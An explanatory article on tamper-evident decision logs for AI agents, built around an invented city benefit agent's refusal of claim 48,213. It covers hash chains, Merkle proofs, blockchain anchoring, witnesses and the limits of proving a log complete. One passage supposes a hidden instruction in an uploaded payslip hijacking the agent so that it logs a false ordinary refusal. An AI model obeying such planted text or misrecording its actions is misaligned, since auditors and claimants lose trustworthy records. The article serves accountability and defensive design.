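# Immutable public decision logs for algorithmic agents: accountability, privacy and faithful reasons

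## What a public decision log contains and what it is meant to prove

A public decision log is a record of an automated agent's decisions, built so that outsiders can detect later changes to it. The entry for each decision contains the inputs, the versions of the model and the rule, the output, the time and any stated reason. The operator, the body that runs the agent, normally also writes the log. Its readers are the courts, regulators, auditors, affected people and wider public to whom the operator must answer. Such logs are often described as "immutable", which is too strong, because an operator can always delete a file from its own machines. Cryptography makes the log "tamper-evident", the usual term for a record whose changes others can detect.

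When a system built on a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) causes harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was running, which data influenced it or who approved its release, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The demand for decision logs comes from this problem.

### The entry for claim 48,213

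Take an invented city whose housing-benefit agent decides 100,000 claims a year. The agent is a language model with access to the city's registers. It reads an application and the attached payslips, works out the household's monthly income, compares it with the limit in the city's benefit rule and issues a decision with a short reason. One morning it refuses claim 48,213. The entry might look like this (every value is invented):

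| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | 48,213; 14 April 2026, 10:32:07 |
| Inputs | Application form; three payslips, averaging €2,610 a month; register extract for a household of three |
| Model version | Benefit agent 3.2, with a hash of its weights |
| Rule version | Housing-benefit rule 7: limit of €2,400 a month for a household of three |
| Output | Refused |
| Rationale | "Income above the limit" |
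| Seal | Hash of the previous entry; the city's digital signature |

An agent is software that takes actions as well as producing text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that call tools, query databases, delegate tasks and issue payments. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Two models with the same name can have different weights, so the entry records a hash of the weights next to the name. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from any piece of data. Changing one digit of the income produces a quite different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The city uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check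 that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The signature identifies who vouches for the entry but does not show whether the entry is true.

The rationale is the sentence that the claimant will read. It differs from the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which many language models write before their answer and which can run to pages. Designers disagree about whether a log should keep the trace. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because traces vary between providers and model versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to capture traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The two positions suit different disputes. One case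 that Bindschaedler and colleagues have in mind is a dispute between two organisations over whether an agent had authority to act, which records of the action and the approval would mostly settle. A benefit claimant wants to know why the city refused her, and an entry with no stated reason would leave her little to contest.

The choice of fields limits what anyone can check later. Nian and colleagues state a small theorem that if a verdict on a policy requires certain fields, and even one of them is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", however many events the log holds. Suppose the city requires an officer to review every refusal where the income is within 10% of the limit. The household in the entry above has an income of €2,610, which is 8.75% over the limit, so the requirement applies. But the entry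 has no field for a human check, so nobody could tell from it whether an officer reviewed the refusal.

*Agent Flight Recorder* would fill that gap, since human approval is one of its eight fields. The others are the action the model proposed, the checks on that action, what actually ran, what changed as a result, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. But people still have to choose what these longer entries record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws on Philip Agre's argument from the 1990s that computers record representations of an activity, and that people shape those representations by deciding what to represent. "Monthly income", for example, is a representation that suits a household on a salary but fits badly for one that lives on seasonal work.

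### Where the idea comes from

The sealing techniques are much older than the agents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, described procedures that keep a document private and prevent anyone from back-dating it, even if the time-stamping service colludes. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to protect log files on a machine that an attacker may capture, so that the attacker can neither read the entries made before the break-in nor alter them undetected. Robotics took its model from the aircraft flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for a device or software module that records a robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions for accident investigators. Several proposals from 2026 combine these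 ideas for language-model agents. A manufacturer seals a flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, but a log produced by the operator's own software is closer to a logbook kept by the crew, according to one of these proposals, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

Most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). European law will soon require more, but not publication. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records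 would settle a particular claim about a system.

### Who may ask, and about what

Records have an effect only if somebody is entitled to use them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For claim 48,213 the actor is the city, since software cannot pay compensation or lose an election. The forum could be the claimant, a tribunal, the city's auditor or a regulator, and each would want something different from the log. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because otherwise the actor is merely providing information. He avoids the narrower word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot impose them but still obtain redress.

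By this definition, publishing a log is not enough for accountability. A city that posts 100,000 entries online but answers no questions about them has not given an account to anyone in particular. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence. Their notion of accountability is less demanding than Bovens's, because it requires only that an auditor determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible, not that anyone face consequences.

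In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use English administrative law to work out what evidence a forum would need. A judge who reviews a public decision mostly examines how the official reached it, rather than whether the outcome was right. The judge checks whether the official considered everything relevant, left out what was irrelevant and got the facts right. Cobbe and colleagues call an automated process "reviewable" if the operator keeps the technical and organisational records that allow the same kind of examination, from commissioning and model building through the decisions themselves to later investigation. A reviewer can often do this without understanding the model. For example, suppose that one of the three payslips includes €900 of back pay. A reviewer can calculate from the payslips that the average without it falls to €2,310, which is under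 the limit.

The reviewer cannot learn from the entry who decided that the agent should average three payslips, or whether anyone tested it on people with irregular earnings before it went live. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, which describe how it functioned, and records about it, which cover how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. A decision log consists mainly of records from the system. Ojewale and colleagues would put both kinds in one trail, so that approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal attestations carry the same identifiers as the technical events. If a city did this, a reader could trace "rule 7" in the entry to the official who approved it.

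Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives it, and they warn that indiscriminate recording can make important information hard to find. They insist that operators record what actually happens when the system makes a decision, because manuals and specifications often differ from daily practice. Recording also affects the people who do it. In a survey of 100 practitioners, Chappidi and colleagues found tension between internal and external requirements and some resistance from employees.

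### Four claims that need different evidence

Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check a statement about an agent until the statement specifies a policy, a scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. The evidence can then support the statement, contradict it or leave it undecidable. An operator's assurance that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof" lacks these details. Under this approach, the general claim that a decision log is trustworthy divides into four specific ones: that nobody has altered the entry, that no decision is missing, that the named model and rule produced the decision, and that the stated reason is the real one.

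Alteration is the easiest to test for. A reader recomputes the hash of entry 48,213 and compares it with a copy held by an outside party, which the city can no longer change. Merkle trees reduce the computation needed for a large log by letting a single hash stand for a whole set of entries. The test detects only changes made after the entry was sealed, so the hashes will still match if the city's software recorded a false income in the first place.

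Signatures also don't reveal an entry that was never written. If the agent refuses claim 48,214 and the refusal does not reach the log, every signature still verifies, because the signatures cover only the entries that are there. Financial auditors have long treated the occurrence of recorded events and the completeness of the record as separate questions, as does the auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao and colleagues cite. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Zhao and colleagues propose a second record with a different writer, such as a mail gateway that every outgoing message has to pass through. For the city, a print shop's own count of refusal letters might be enough. A single refusal letter with no log entry shows that the log is incomplete, but supporting the claim that it is complete requires evidence that rules out any unlogged decision.

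A complete and unaltered log may still name the wrong software. The city's system might have recorded version 3.2 while one server was still running 3.1 that morning. An auditor can replay the decision by running the recorded model and rule again on the recorded inputs to see whether the refusal recurs. Kroll and co-authors proposed cryptographic proofs that would tie a decision to a rule even if the rule stays secret.

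The stated reason is the hardest of the four because it concerns causes inside the model. A replay may well return the same refusal and the same reason without showing that the reason caused the refusal. "Income above the limit" could be true of the household and still have played no part in the outcome, if the model was reacting to the postcode and would have refused at €2,300 as well. In the back-pay case, the reason is faithful because the income figure did drive the refusal, but the figure is wrong. Ojewale and colleagues accept that audit trails offer traceability "but not causal explanation". To find out whether a rationale is faithful, researchers have to experiment on the model, for instance by changing an input and checking whether the decision and the reason change with it.

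### Two senses of "public"

A public log may let anyone read its entries, or it may publish only hashes of the entries while the operator keeps the entries themselves. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) described the basis for the second, weaker arrangement when they noted that a hash can turn a document into a publicly observable event without revealing its contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts only a 32-byte hash for each batch of events, with a pointer to the previous batch, on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). It can encrypt the contents and store them elsewhere, with a separate key for each event, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

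Published seals may be enough for the claimant. If the city gives her her entry and the hashes that connect it to the public seal, she can verify that nobody has rewritten the entry since the seal was published. But the seals look like random characters, so a newspaper can't use them to find out whether the agent refuses one district more often than another. Publishing the entries would let the newspaper count refusals by district, but it would also expose the income and household size of 100,000 claimants a year to their neighbours. For organisations that cannot share raw logs, Ojewale and colleagues describe an intermediate option, which is to share a signed reference to the entry with a few harmless fields, such as the model version.

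Published seals also leave the operator in control of the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the blockchain guarantees only that a commitment exists. Obtaining the entry, the proof and the decryption key requires a separate arrangement between the operator and those who may want to see them. For claim 48,213, that would have to be a legal right of access or a tribunal's order. If the city has lost the entry by then, it cannot be recovered from the seal.

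## How a log makes later changes detectable

Suppose the city wants to change entry 48,213 a month after the refusal, perhaps to add an officer's review that never took place. The city can edit the file, but the edited version should no longer match a value that someone outside the city already holds. Log designers combine several techniques because each one alone leaves a way to hide a change.

### Hash chains

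In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the idea to the time-stamping scheme of Haber and Stornetta. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, gives the rule for a proposed agent-logging format, which in simplified notation is:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical form of entry N − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. The canonical form fixes details such as field order and number formatting, because two programs could otherwise store the same entry slightly differently and compute different hashes.

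If the city edits entry 48,213, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 48,214. The city can correct the copy, but this changes the hash of 48,214 and breaks the match with 48,215, and so on up to the newest entry. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them also breaks the chain.

A bare chain has two weaknesses. The newest entry has no successor, so nothing in the chain shows a change to it. The city can also change entry 48,213 and recompute its hash and those of the 51,787 later entries that year, producing a valid chain with a false history. This would take a computer a few seconds. Microsoft's *ADR-0017*, a design record for the company's agent-governance software, acknowledges that its hash chain offers no protection against replacing the whole chain. A reader could detect the replacement only by comparing the new chain with a hash kept from the original.

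Chains are also slow to check. To connect entry 48,213 to the newest hash, the claimant would need something from every entry in between.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs until one is left. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so take a toy version with two digits. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Eight entries, for claims 48,209 to 48,216, then give this tree (all values are invented):

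| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 12, 47, 80, 35, 61, 09, 28, 74 |
| Pairs | 65, 85, 46, 02 |
| Groups of four | 90, 52 |
| Merkle root | 34 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, so its hash is 65. Claim 48,213 is the fifth entry, and its hash is 61.

The claimant knows the published root, 34, and wants to check that her entry belongs under it. The city sends her an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, 09, 02 and 90. She hashes her own entry to get 61 and combines it with 09, which gives 46. Combining 46 with 02 gives 52, and combining 90 with 52 gives 34, which matches the root. If the city had altered her entry so that its hash became 62, the same steps would have given 49, then 61, then 97, which does not match.

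With the toy rule, the city could easily find a different set of hashes that leads from the altered entry to 34. SHA-256 makes this infeasible.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The city's 100,000 entries need a tree with 17 levels of pairing, because 16 levels can hold only 65,536 entries and 17 can hold 131,072. The claimant therefore needs 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 agent actions, which matches the 14 hashes that the same calculation gives. Zhang also reports that Crosby and Wallach, who developed tree structures for tamper-evident logs, needed only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

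The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two, so some programs fill the gaps in the hash tree by repeating the last hash. A list that ends in one copy of an entry can then have the same root as a list that ends in two. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, removes this ambiguity by signing the number of entries together with the root.

### Signed roots and consistency proofs

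When the city signs a root, it commits to one version of the log at one moment. In Beshane's design, the signed statement also covers the first and last entry numbers, the time range, the policy in force and the hash of the previous statement. A reader has to get the city's public key from somewhere other than the log, because an attacker could otherwise rewrite the log, sign it with a new key and supply the matching public key.

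Each new entry changes the log's root. A reader with last month's root can use a consistency proof to check that the city has only added entries since then. Suppose an auditor saved the root of the toy log when it had six entries. That root was 92, made by combining 90 (the first four entries) with 46 (the next two). The log now has eight entries and the root 34. The city sends the auditor 90, 46 and 02. She combines 90 with 46 and gets 92, the root she saved. She then combines 46 with 02 to get 52, and 90 with 52 to get 34, the current root. Both roots are built from 90 and 46, so the first six entries have not changed.

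### Two logs for two readers

The city could pass all these tests and still keep two logs. It could show the claimant a log in which entry 48,213 has no human check, and show the tribunal another in which the same entry says an officer approved the refusal. Both logs would have valid chains, signatures and consistency proofs. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or forking the log.

If the city signed two different roots for the same number of entries, they would prove that it had forked its log, but someone has to see both. Neither Zhang's system nor Beshane's detects a fork unless readers compare roots or an outside witness keeps them. Beshane's system also does not cover rollback, in which the operator restores an older copy of the entire log. The older copy is fully valid, so only a reader who remembers a later root can tell that entries have disappeared.

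One remedy is for an independent body to receive every root or every record. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, draft of April 2026) gives this job to a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian rejects any record that fails to continue the chain and signs a receipt for each one it accepts. According to the draft, the guarantees "are void" if the operator and the custodian are the same body, and if the two collude, a reader who relies only on that custodian's receipts cannot detect it. A city could reduce this risk by sending its roots to several witnesses, such as a university, a newspaper and the national audit office, because a fork would then require all of them to cooperate.

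The other remedy is to publish each root somewhere that everyone reads the same copy. This is the argument for a public blockchain.

### What each layer catches, and at what cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers separately in September 2026. They built five versions of Agent Flight Recorder, each of which added one component to the version before:

| Version | Edit | Delete | Reorder | Fork | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event |
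|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 | 272 |
| With structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 476 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 | 512 |
| With blockchain anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 | 512 |

The percentages are detection rates. The researchers made each type of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two. The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the final event, one of the ten positions, for the reason given above. The Merkle version caught these because it had already stored the final event's hash when it closed the batch. Only the anchored version detected forks, since a forked log produces roots that differ from those on the blockchain. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

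These rates reflect the design's logic more than its resistance to a determined attacker. The hash chain can reach 90% only if the attacker changes an event without recomputing the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them, as the city could, would leave no break in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues restrict the results to their stated evidence model and note that detecting whether a log was cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

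Sealing the log takes very little computing time or storage. The full system takes about 48 microseconds to record an event and plain logging takes 20.3, so sealing adds about 27. The abstract mistakenly describes the full 48 as added time. If the city recorded one event per claim, sealing would add less than three seconds of computing time a year, and the log would occupy about 51 megabytes. Roughly one event in a hundred takes much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction. The workloads were mainly synthetic. The only real ones were five recordings of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, which showed the same pattern at lower absolute times.

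Waiting for the disk takes longer than the cryptography. Beshane found that each signed record took a median of 0.14 milliseconds when the program left it in the computer's memory, where a power cut could erase it, and 16 milliseconds when the program waited for the operating system to report it safely stored. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. The slower rate might not be enough for a stock exchange, but it would let the city record its whole year of claims in seven minutes. Building and signing a tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

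Anchoring is the only layer that incurs fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure how much computation each anchor uses, then estimated the cost using assumed fees and a assumed price of $2,500 for ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency. With one anchor per 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a "layer 2", a cheaper network that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. These figures are projections, and fees fluctuate.

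If the city anchored only one root a day, it would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum at the same prices, or 84 cents on the layer 2. But until the day's root is public, the city can rewrite anything it has recorded since the previous one. The agent refused claim 48,213 at 10:32 a.m., so a root published at midnight would leave the city more than 13 hours to change that record undetected.

### Where to put the root

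Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They base this on an analysis of trust assumptions, and did not build or test a version with any other kind of anchor.

Even on a blockchain, readers have to know beforehand which address belongs to the city, and the city has to publish that address some other way. If it gave different readers different addresses, it could anchor a different log at each. The operator can also delay an anchor while it decides what the log should contain, and nobody will notice unless someone is checking that anchors appear on schedule.

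Microsoft rejected blockchain designs because of their operational complexity and latency. Its software checks an agent's actions before they happen and can spend less than a millisecond on the log. Latency is a weak reason to reject periodic anchoring, which can run in the background, and the median time did not rise in the Flight Recorder test. Complexity is a better reason, because a city that anchors to a blockchain has to guard another secret key, hold cryptocurrency to pay the fees and depend on a network that it does not control. However, Microsoft left out external anchoring altogether, so someone could replace the whole log without being detected.

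A time-stamping authority is simpler. The operator sends it a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses these time-stamps in NovaFabric, and Sharif added them as an option in August 2026. They are good evidence against back-dating. But an authority that signs whatever hash it receives will also sign the roots of two conflicting logs, so time-stamps alone do not rule out equivocation.

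Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. It preserves the entry itself, which nobody could restore from a root. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for an organisation's internal audits, and Emirdag requires both. But if the city owns the storage, outsiders have to trust the city's claim that nobody replaced the whole device.

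A transparency log is a Merkle tree run as a public service that provides consistency proofs to anyone who asks. It works well where the parties already accept a common referee, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that it may then be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The benefit claim fits this description fairly well, because the claimant and the city are already subject to the same tribunal and public auditor, either of which could keep a copy of the daily roots. The case for a blockchain is stronger between companies in different countries, or where people distrust every public body that might hold the roots.

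### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may give someone a certificate for a site they don't control. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the specification for the logs in 2013. Zhang reports that the system now covers billions of certificates.

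The authority submits each certificate to one or more logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Major browsers reject certificates without such promises. Site owners, or monitoring services they hire, check the logs for certificates the owners never requested. Monitors also recompute the Merkle roots and check that each new root is consistent with the old ones. They have to compare the roots they have received with one another, a practice known as gossip, to catch a log that shows different trees to different readers.

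Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log the certificates they issue, because an unlogged certificate is of little use in browsers. The city has no equivalent reason to log a refusal, which takes effect whether or not the city logs it.

In the summer of 2021, a single flipped bit forced the certificate authority DigiCert to close one of these logs, Yeti 2022, to new certificates and open a replacement. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found that the log's published root did not match the certificates in it. The bit had flipped in a stored hash, and the log's software had built the tree from the damaged value and signed the result. Restoring the correct hash would have produced roots inconsistent with the ones DigiCert had already signed, just as tampering would. DigiCert could not keep the damaged hash either, because nobody can construct a certificate that matches it.

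The monitoring worked, since an outsider noticed the fault by recomputing the root. But nobody could tell from the proofs whether the fault was an accident or fraud, and the log had no way to recover from either. A decision log needs procedures for handling errors in its contents and damage to its sealing. Errors in the contents are easier to handle. If the city discovers that it counted back pay as regular income, it can leave entry 48,213 as it is and add a correction that points back to it. Damage to the sealing may force the city to start a new log, so it should keep the old roots and have its witnesses record why the old log ended.

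### The status of the standards

Nobody has yet standardised such a log for AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF labels both Sharif's and Emirdag's documents as individual drafts, not assigned to any publication stream. The first page of Sharif's draft lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is only the author's aim. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) had reached its seventh version by late November 2026 and was still an individual draft.

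SCITT is an IETF working group on supply-chain records. It has a published specification, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. The specification describes a general way to register signed statements in a transparency log, and many of the agent drafts build on it. In November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents separately from the group's own work, and a large share of them were about agents. An operator that advertises compliance with one of these drafts is following one author's proposal, which may change or expire.

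The drafts also differ on basic points such as the log's structure. Emirdag uses a hash chain and treats the custodian's signed receipt as the proof of inclusion, so a reader must either trust the custodian or follow the chain. AGTP-LOG, another draft in the IETF's archive, adopts the Merkle trees of Certificate Transparency but leaves the roles of witnesses and monitors, who would detect a fork, to a later revision.

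### What sealing cannot protect

In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey described a limit that applies to all these methods: they protect only entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. In their scheme, the machine authenticates each log entry with a secret key, then runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key. He cannot work backwards to the morning's keys, so he cannot forge the morning's entries without detection. But he can write anything he likes from noon onwards, and those entries will verify. Anchoring the log every hour instead of every day shortens the period in which he can rewrite recent entries, but it does not prevent him from adding false ones.

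Schneier and Kelsey considered an outsider who breaks into an honest operator's machine. A claimant who suspects the city is in a weaker position, because the city has held the keys from the beginning. The log starts to protect her only when a root leaves the city's control. Seyedkazemi Ardebili accepts the same limit for NovaFabric, where whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will expose.

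A seal also does not correct an honest mistake. If the register still listed a household of three after another child was born, the 17 hashes would prove only that the city had recorded three people.

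## Getting every decision and its inputs into the log

Before an entry can be sealed, software has to detect that the agent made a decision and record what it was. Where in the system this happens limits what the entry can contain and determines who could falsify it.

### Where to record a decision

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates logging built into the agent's own software from logging that intercepts traffic at an outside boundary, such as a gateway. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the system receiving the agent's request should make the record. Suppose the agent handled claim 48,213 by asking a national population register for the household's size, averaging the payslips, comparing the result with the limit and sending a refusal to the print shop. The record of that refusal would differ depending on which of these three places it was made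 in.

Logging inside the agent can capture all of this, including the averaging and any dropped drafts. According to Figuera, every commercial monitoring product for agents records either this way or through a proxy that the operator runs. But the code that acts also writes the record, so if a hidden instruction in an uploaded payslip took over the agent, it could make the agent log an ordinary refusal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

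A gateway is a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. It can record the exact query to the register and the exact reply, and it can block a call before it runs. It cannot record calculations inside the model or anything that bypasses it, such as an old script with its own database password. If the agent never acts on an application, the gateway also has no call to record.

The register could keep its own record that the city asked about this household at 10:31 and received the answer "three people". The city cannot edit that record, but the register has no information about what the city did with the answer. A payment office's records would be even less useful for refusals, because a refusal produces no payment.

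Figuera's protocol, Sello, turns such notes into signed receipts. The agent carries an access token that contains its owner's public key. When the agent calls a service, the service checks the token and writes a receipt with the outcome, the time and hashes of the request and reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log, where the owner can find it. Figuera acknowledges that there is no receipt if the agent avoids the service, that services could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

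Sello is meant for an owner whose agent runs on someone else's servers. In the benefit case the city is both owner and operator, so the receipts would go to the party the claimant distrusts. The receipts would help her only if the register also encrypted a copy for the public auditor.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not make completeness a goal of Agent Flight Recorder, because an action that bypasses the gateway never reaches the recorder. The links between batches would reveal a missing batch, but an event left out of a batch would go undetected. They call this a fundamental boundary of software-based audit.

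Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of a similar limit. Suppose an agent refuses three borderline claims and an officer reviews each one. Now suppose the agent also refuses a fourth claim, which nobody reviews, and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a reader who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Every refusal had a review" would be wrong in the second case and "some refusal had none" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Even hashes held by outsiders don't help, because the missing refusal never changed them.

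The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate, though outside records can lose entries too. Even so, keeping a record outside the agent's software can make a large practical difference. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and co-authors planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

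Comparing the log with an outside record can also reveal a discrepancy without showing its cause. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The city could avoid part of this problem by giving the agent its own print-shop account that no officer can use.

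### What an auditor needs from the record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five conditions, which they call dimensions, for a defensible verdict on something an agent did:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | In the case of claim 48,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Which household the agent looked up, and what the register replied |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any earlier draft, failed check, retry or human approval |
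| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | Whether an officer reviewed a refusal so close to the limit |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the claimant's application through the agent to each tool, with any officer who approved |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | The hashes and signatures on the entry |

Each can fail while the others hold. If a log records "register queried" but omits the household and the reply, it covers the action without making it recoverable. Lifecycle coverage is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent first left out the €900 of back pay, calculated a total of €2,310 and drafted an approval. An automatic check rejected the draft because the total did not match the payslips, and on its second attempt the agent refused the claim. A log of only the final output would show an ordinary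 refusal, and the claimant would never learn of the draft that best supports her appeal.

Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem.

The missing approval field causes trouble in the third dimension. If no relevant step contains a field that the rule needs, the verdict is undecidable (Proposition 1 in the paper, the theorem mentioned earlier). The proposition applies only to rules that a machine can check, such as "an officer must review refusals within 10% of the limit", not to ones like "treat claimants fairly".

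Omitting one field therefore affects a whole class of decisions. If 6,000 (an invented figure) of the city's refusals each year fall within 10% of the limit, nobody can tell from the log whether officers reviewed any of them, even if it records a million more register queries. This is true only if the field is missing from every relevant step. If the officers' case-management system records each review and the auditor can obtain those records, the rule may become checkable again. Adding the field to the log in May would not show whether officers reviewed April's refusals.

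Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approval field to hold the approver's identity, the time, the prompt the approver saw and, in real deployments, a signature that ties the approver to that action. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents often record their own approvals, in which case the entry shows only that somebody clicked a button under a certain account. They would have a separate authorisation server record the approval. Even then, the log cannot show what the officer understood. An officer who approves 40 refusals in two minutes leaves 40 valid signatures, although the timestamps would give an auditor good reason to ask questions.

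### Measurements of current systems

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements. For the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these security flaws do not measure auditability, but they argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, though the number is less certain than it looks because only 134 of the findings fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A scan of public code is also weak evidence about a system that a city has commissioned for itself.

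The second set concerns Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call against a policy before it runs and then writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. This is far more than Agent Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds because it includes a network round trip and the policy check, but it is still small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. If the city's agent made five tool calls per claim, the gateway would add about 70 minutes of waiting in total across the year's 100,000 claims.

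False alarms could be a bigger problem for the city than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test set, but it also flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If the same rate held for the city's 500,000 calls a year, officers would face about 6,000 false alarms annually. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, and benefit work may differ from the test calls, so the city would have to measure its own rate.

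The third set covers what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. The method leaves a statistical signal in each agent's words, which an auditor with the right key can use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

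This could help reconstruct how several agents produced a joint report. It could not show what the register returned or whether an officer approved the refusal, and Nian and colleagues do not claim that it can check policies or repair altered records. The operator also has to build the signal in before the agents write anything, so a city that has neglected its logs would probably lack the signal too.

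### Exposing a missing decision

Readers can detect an omission only if they have something to compare the log with. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on evidence from agent evaluations, concludes that verification needs a set of records that somebody has committed to in advance. Sequence numbers can provide such a set, depending on who assigns them and when. If the logging software numbers entries as it writes them, a refusal it never records gets no number and leaves no gap.

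The city could instead number each application on arrival and publish a hash of the day's list before the agent starts work. Every number would then need an outcome in the log, even if only "withdrawn" or "still pending", so anyone reading the log would see if one was missing. This would not reveal an application that the city never numbered, so applicants would also need a signed acknowledgement when they apply.

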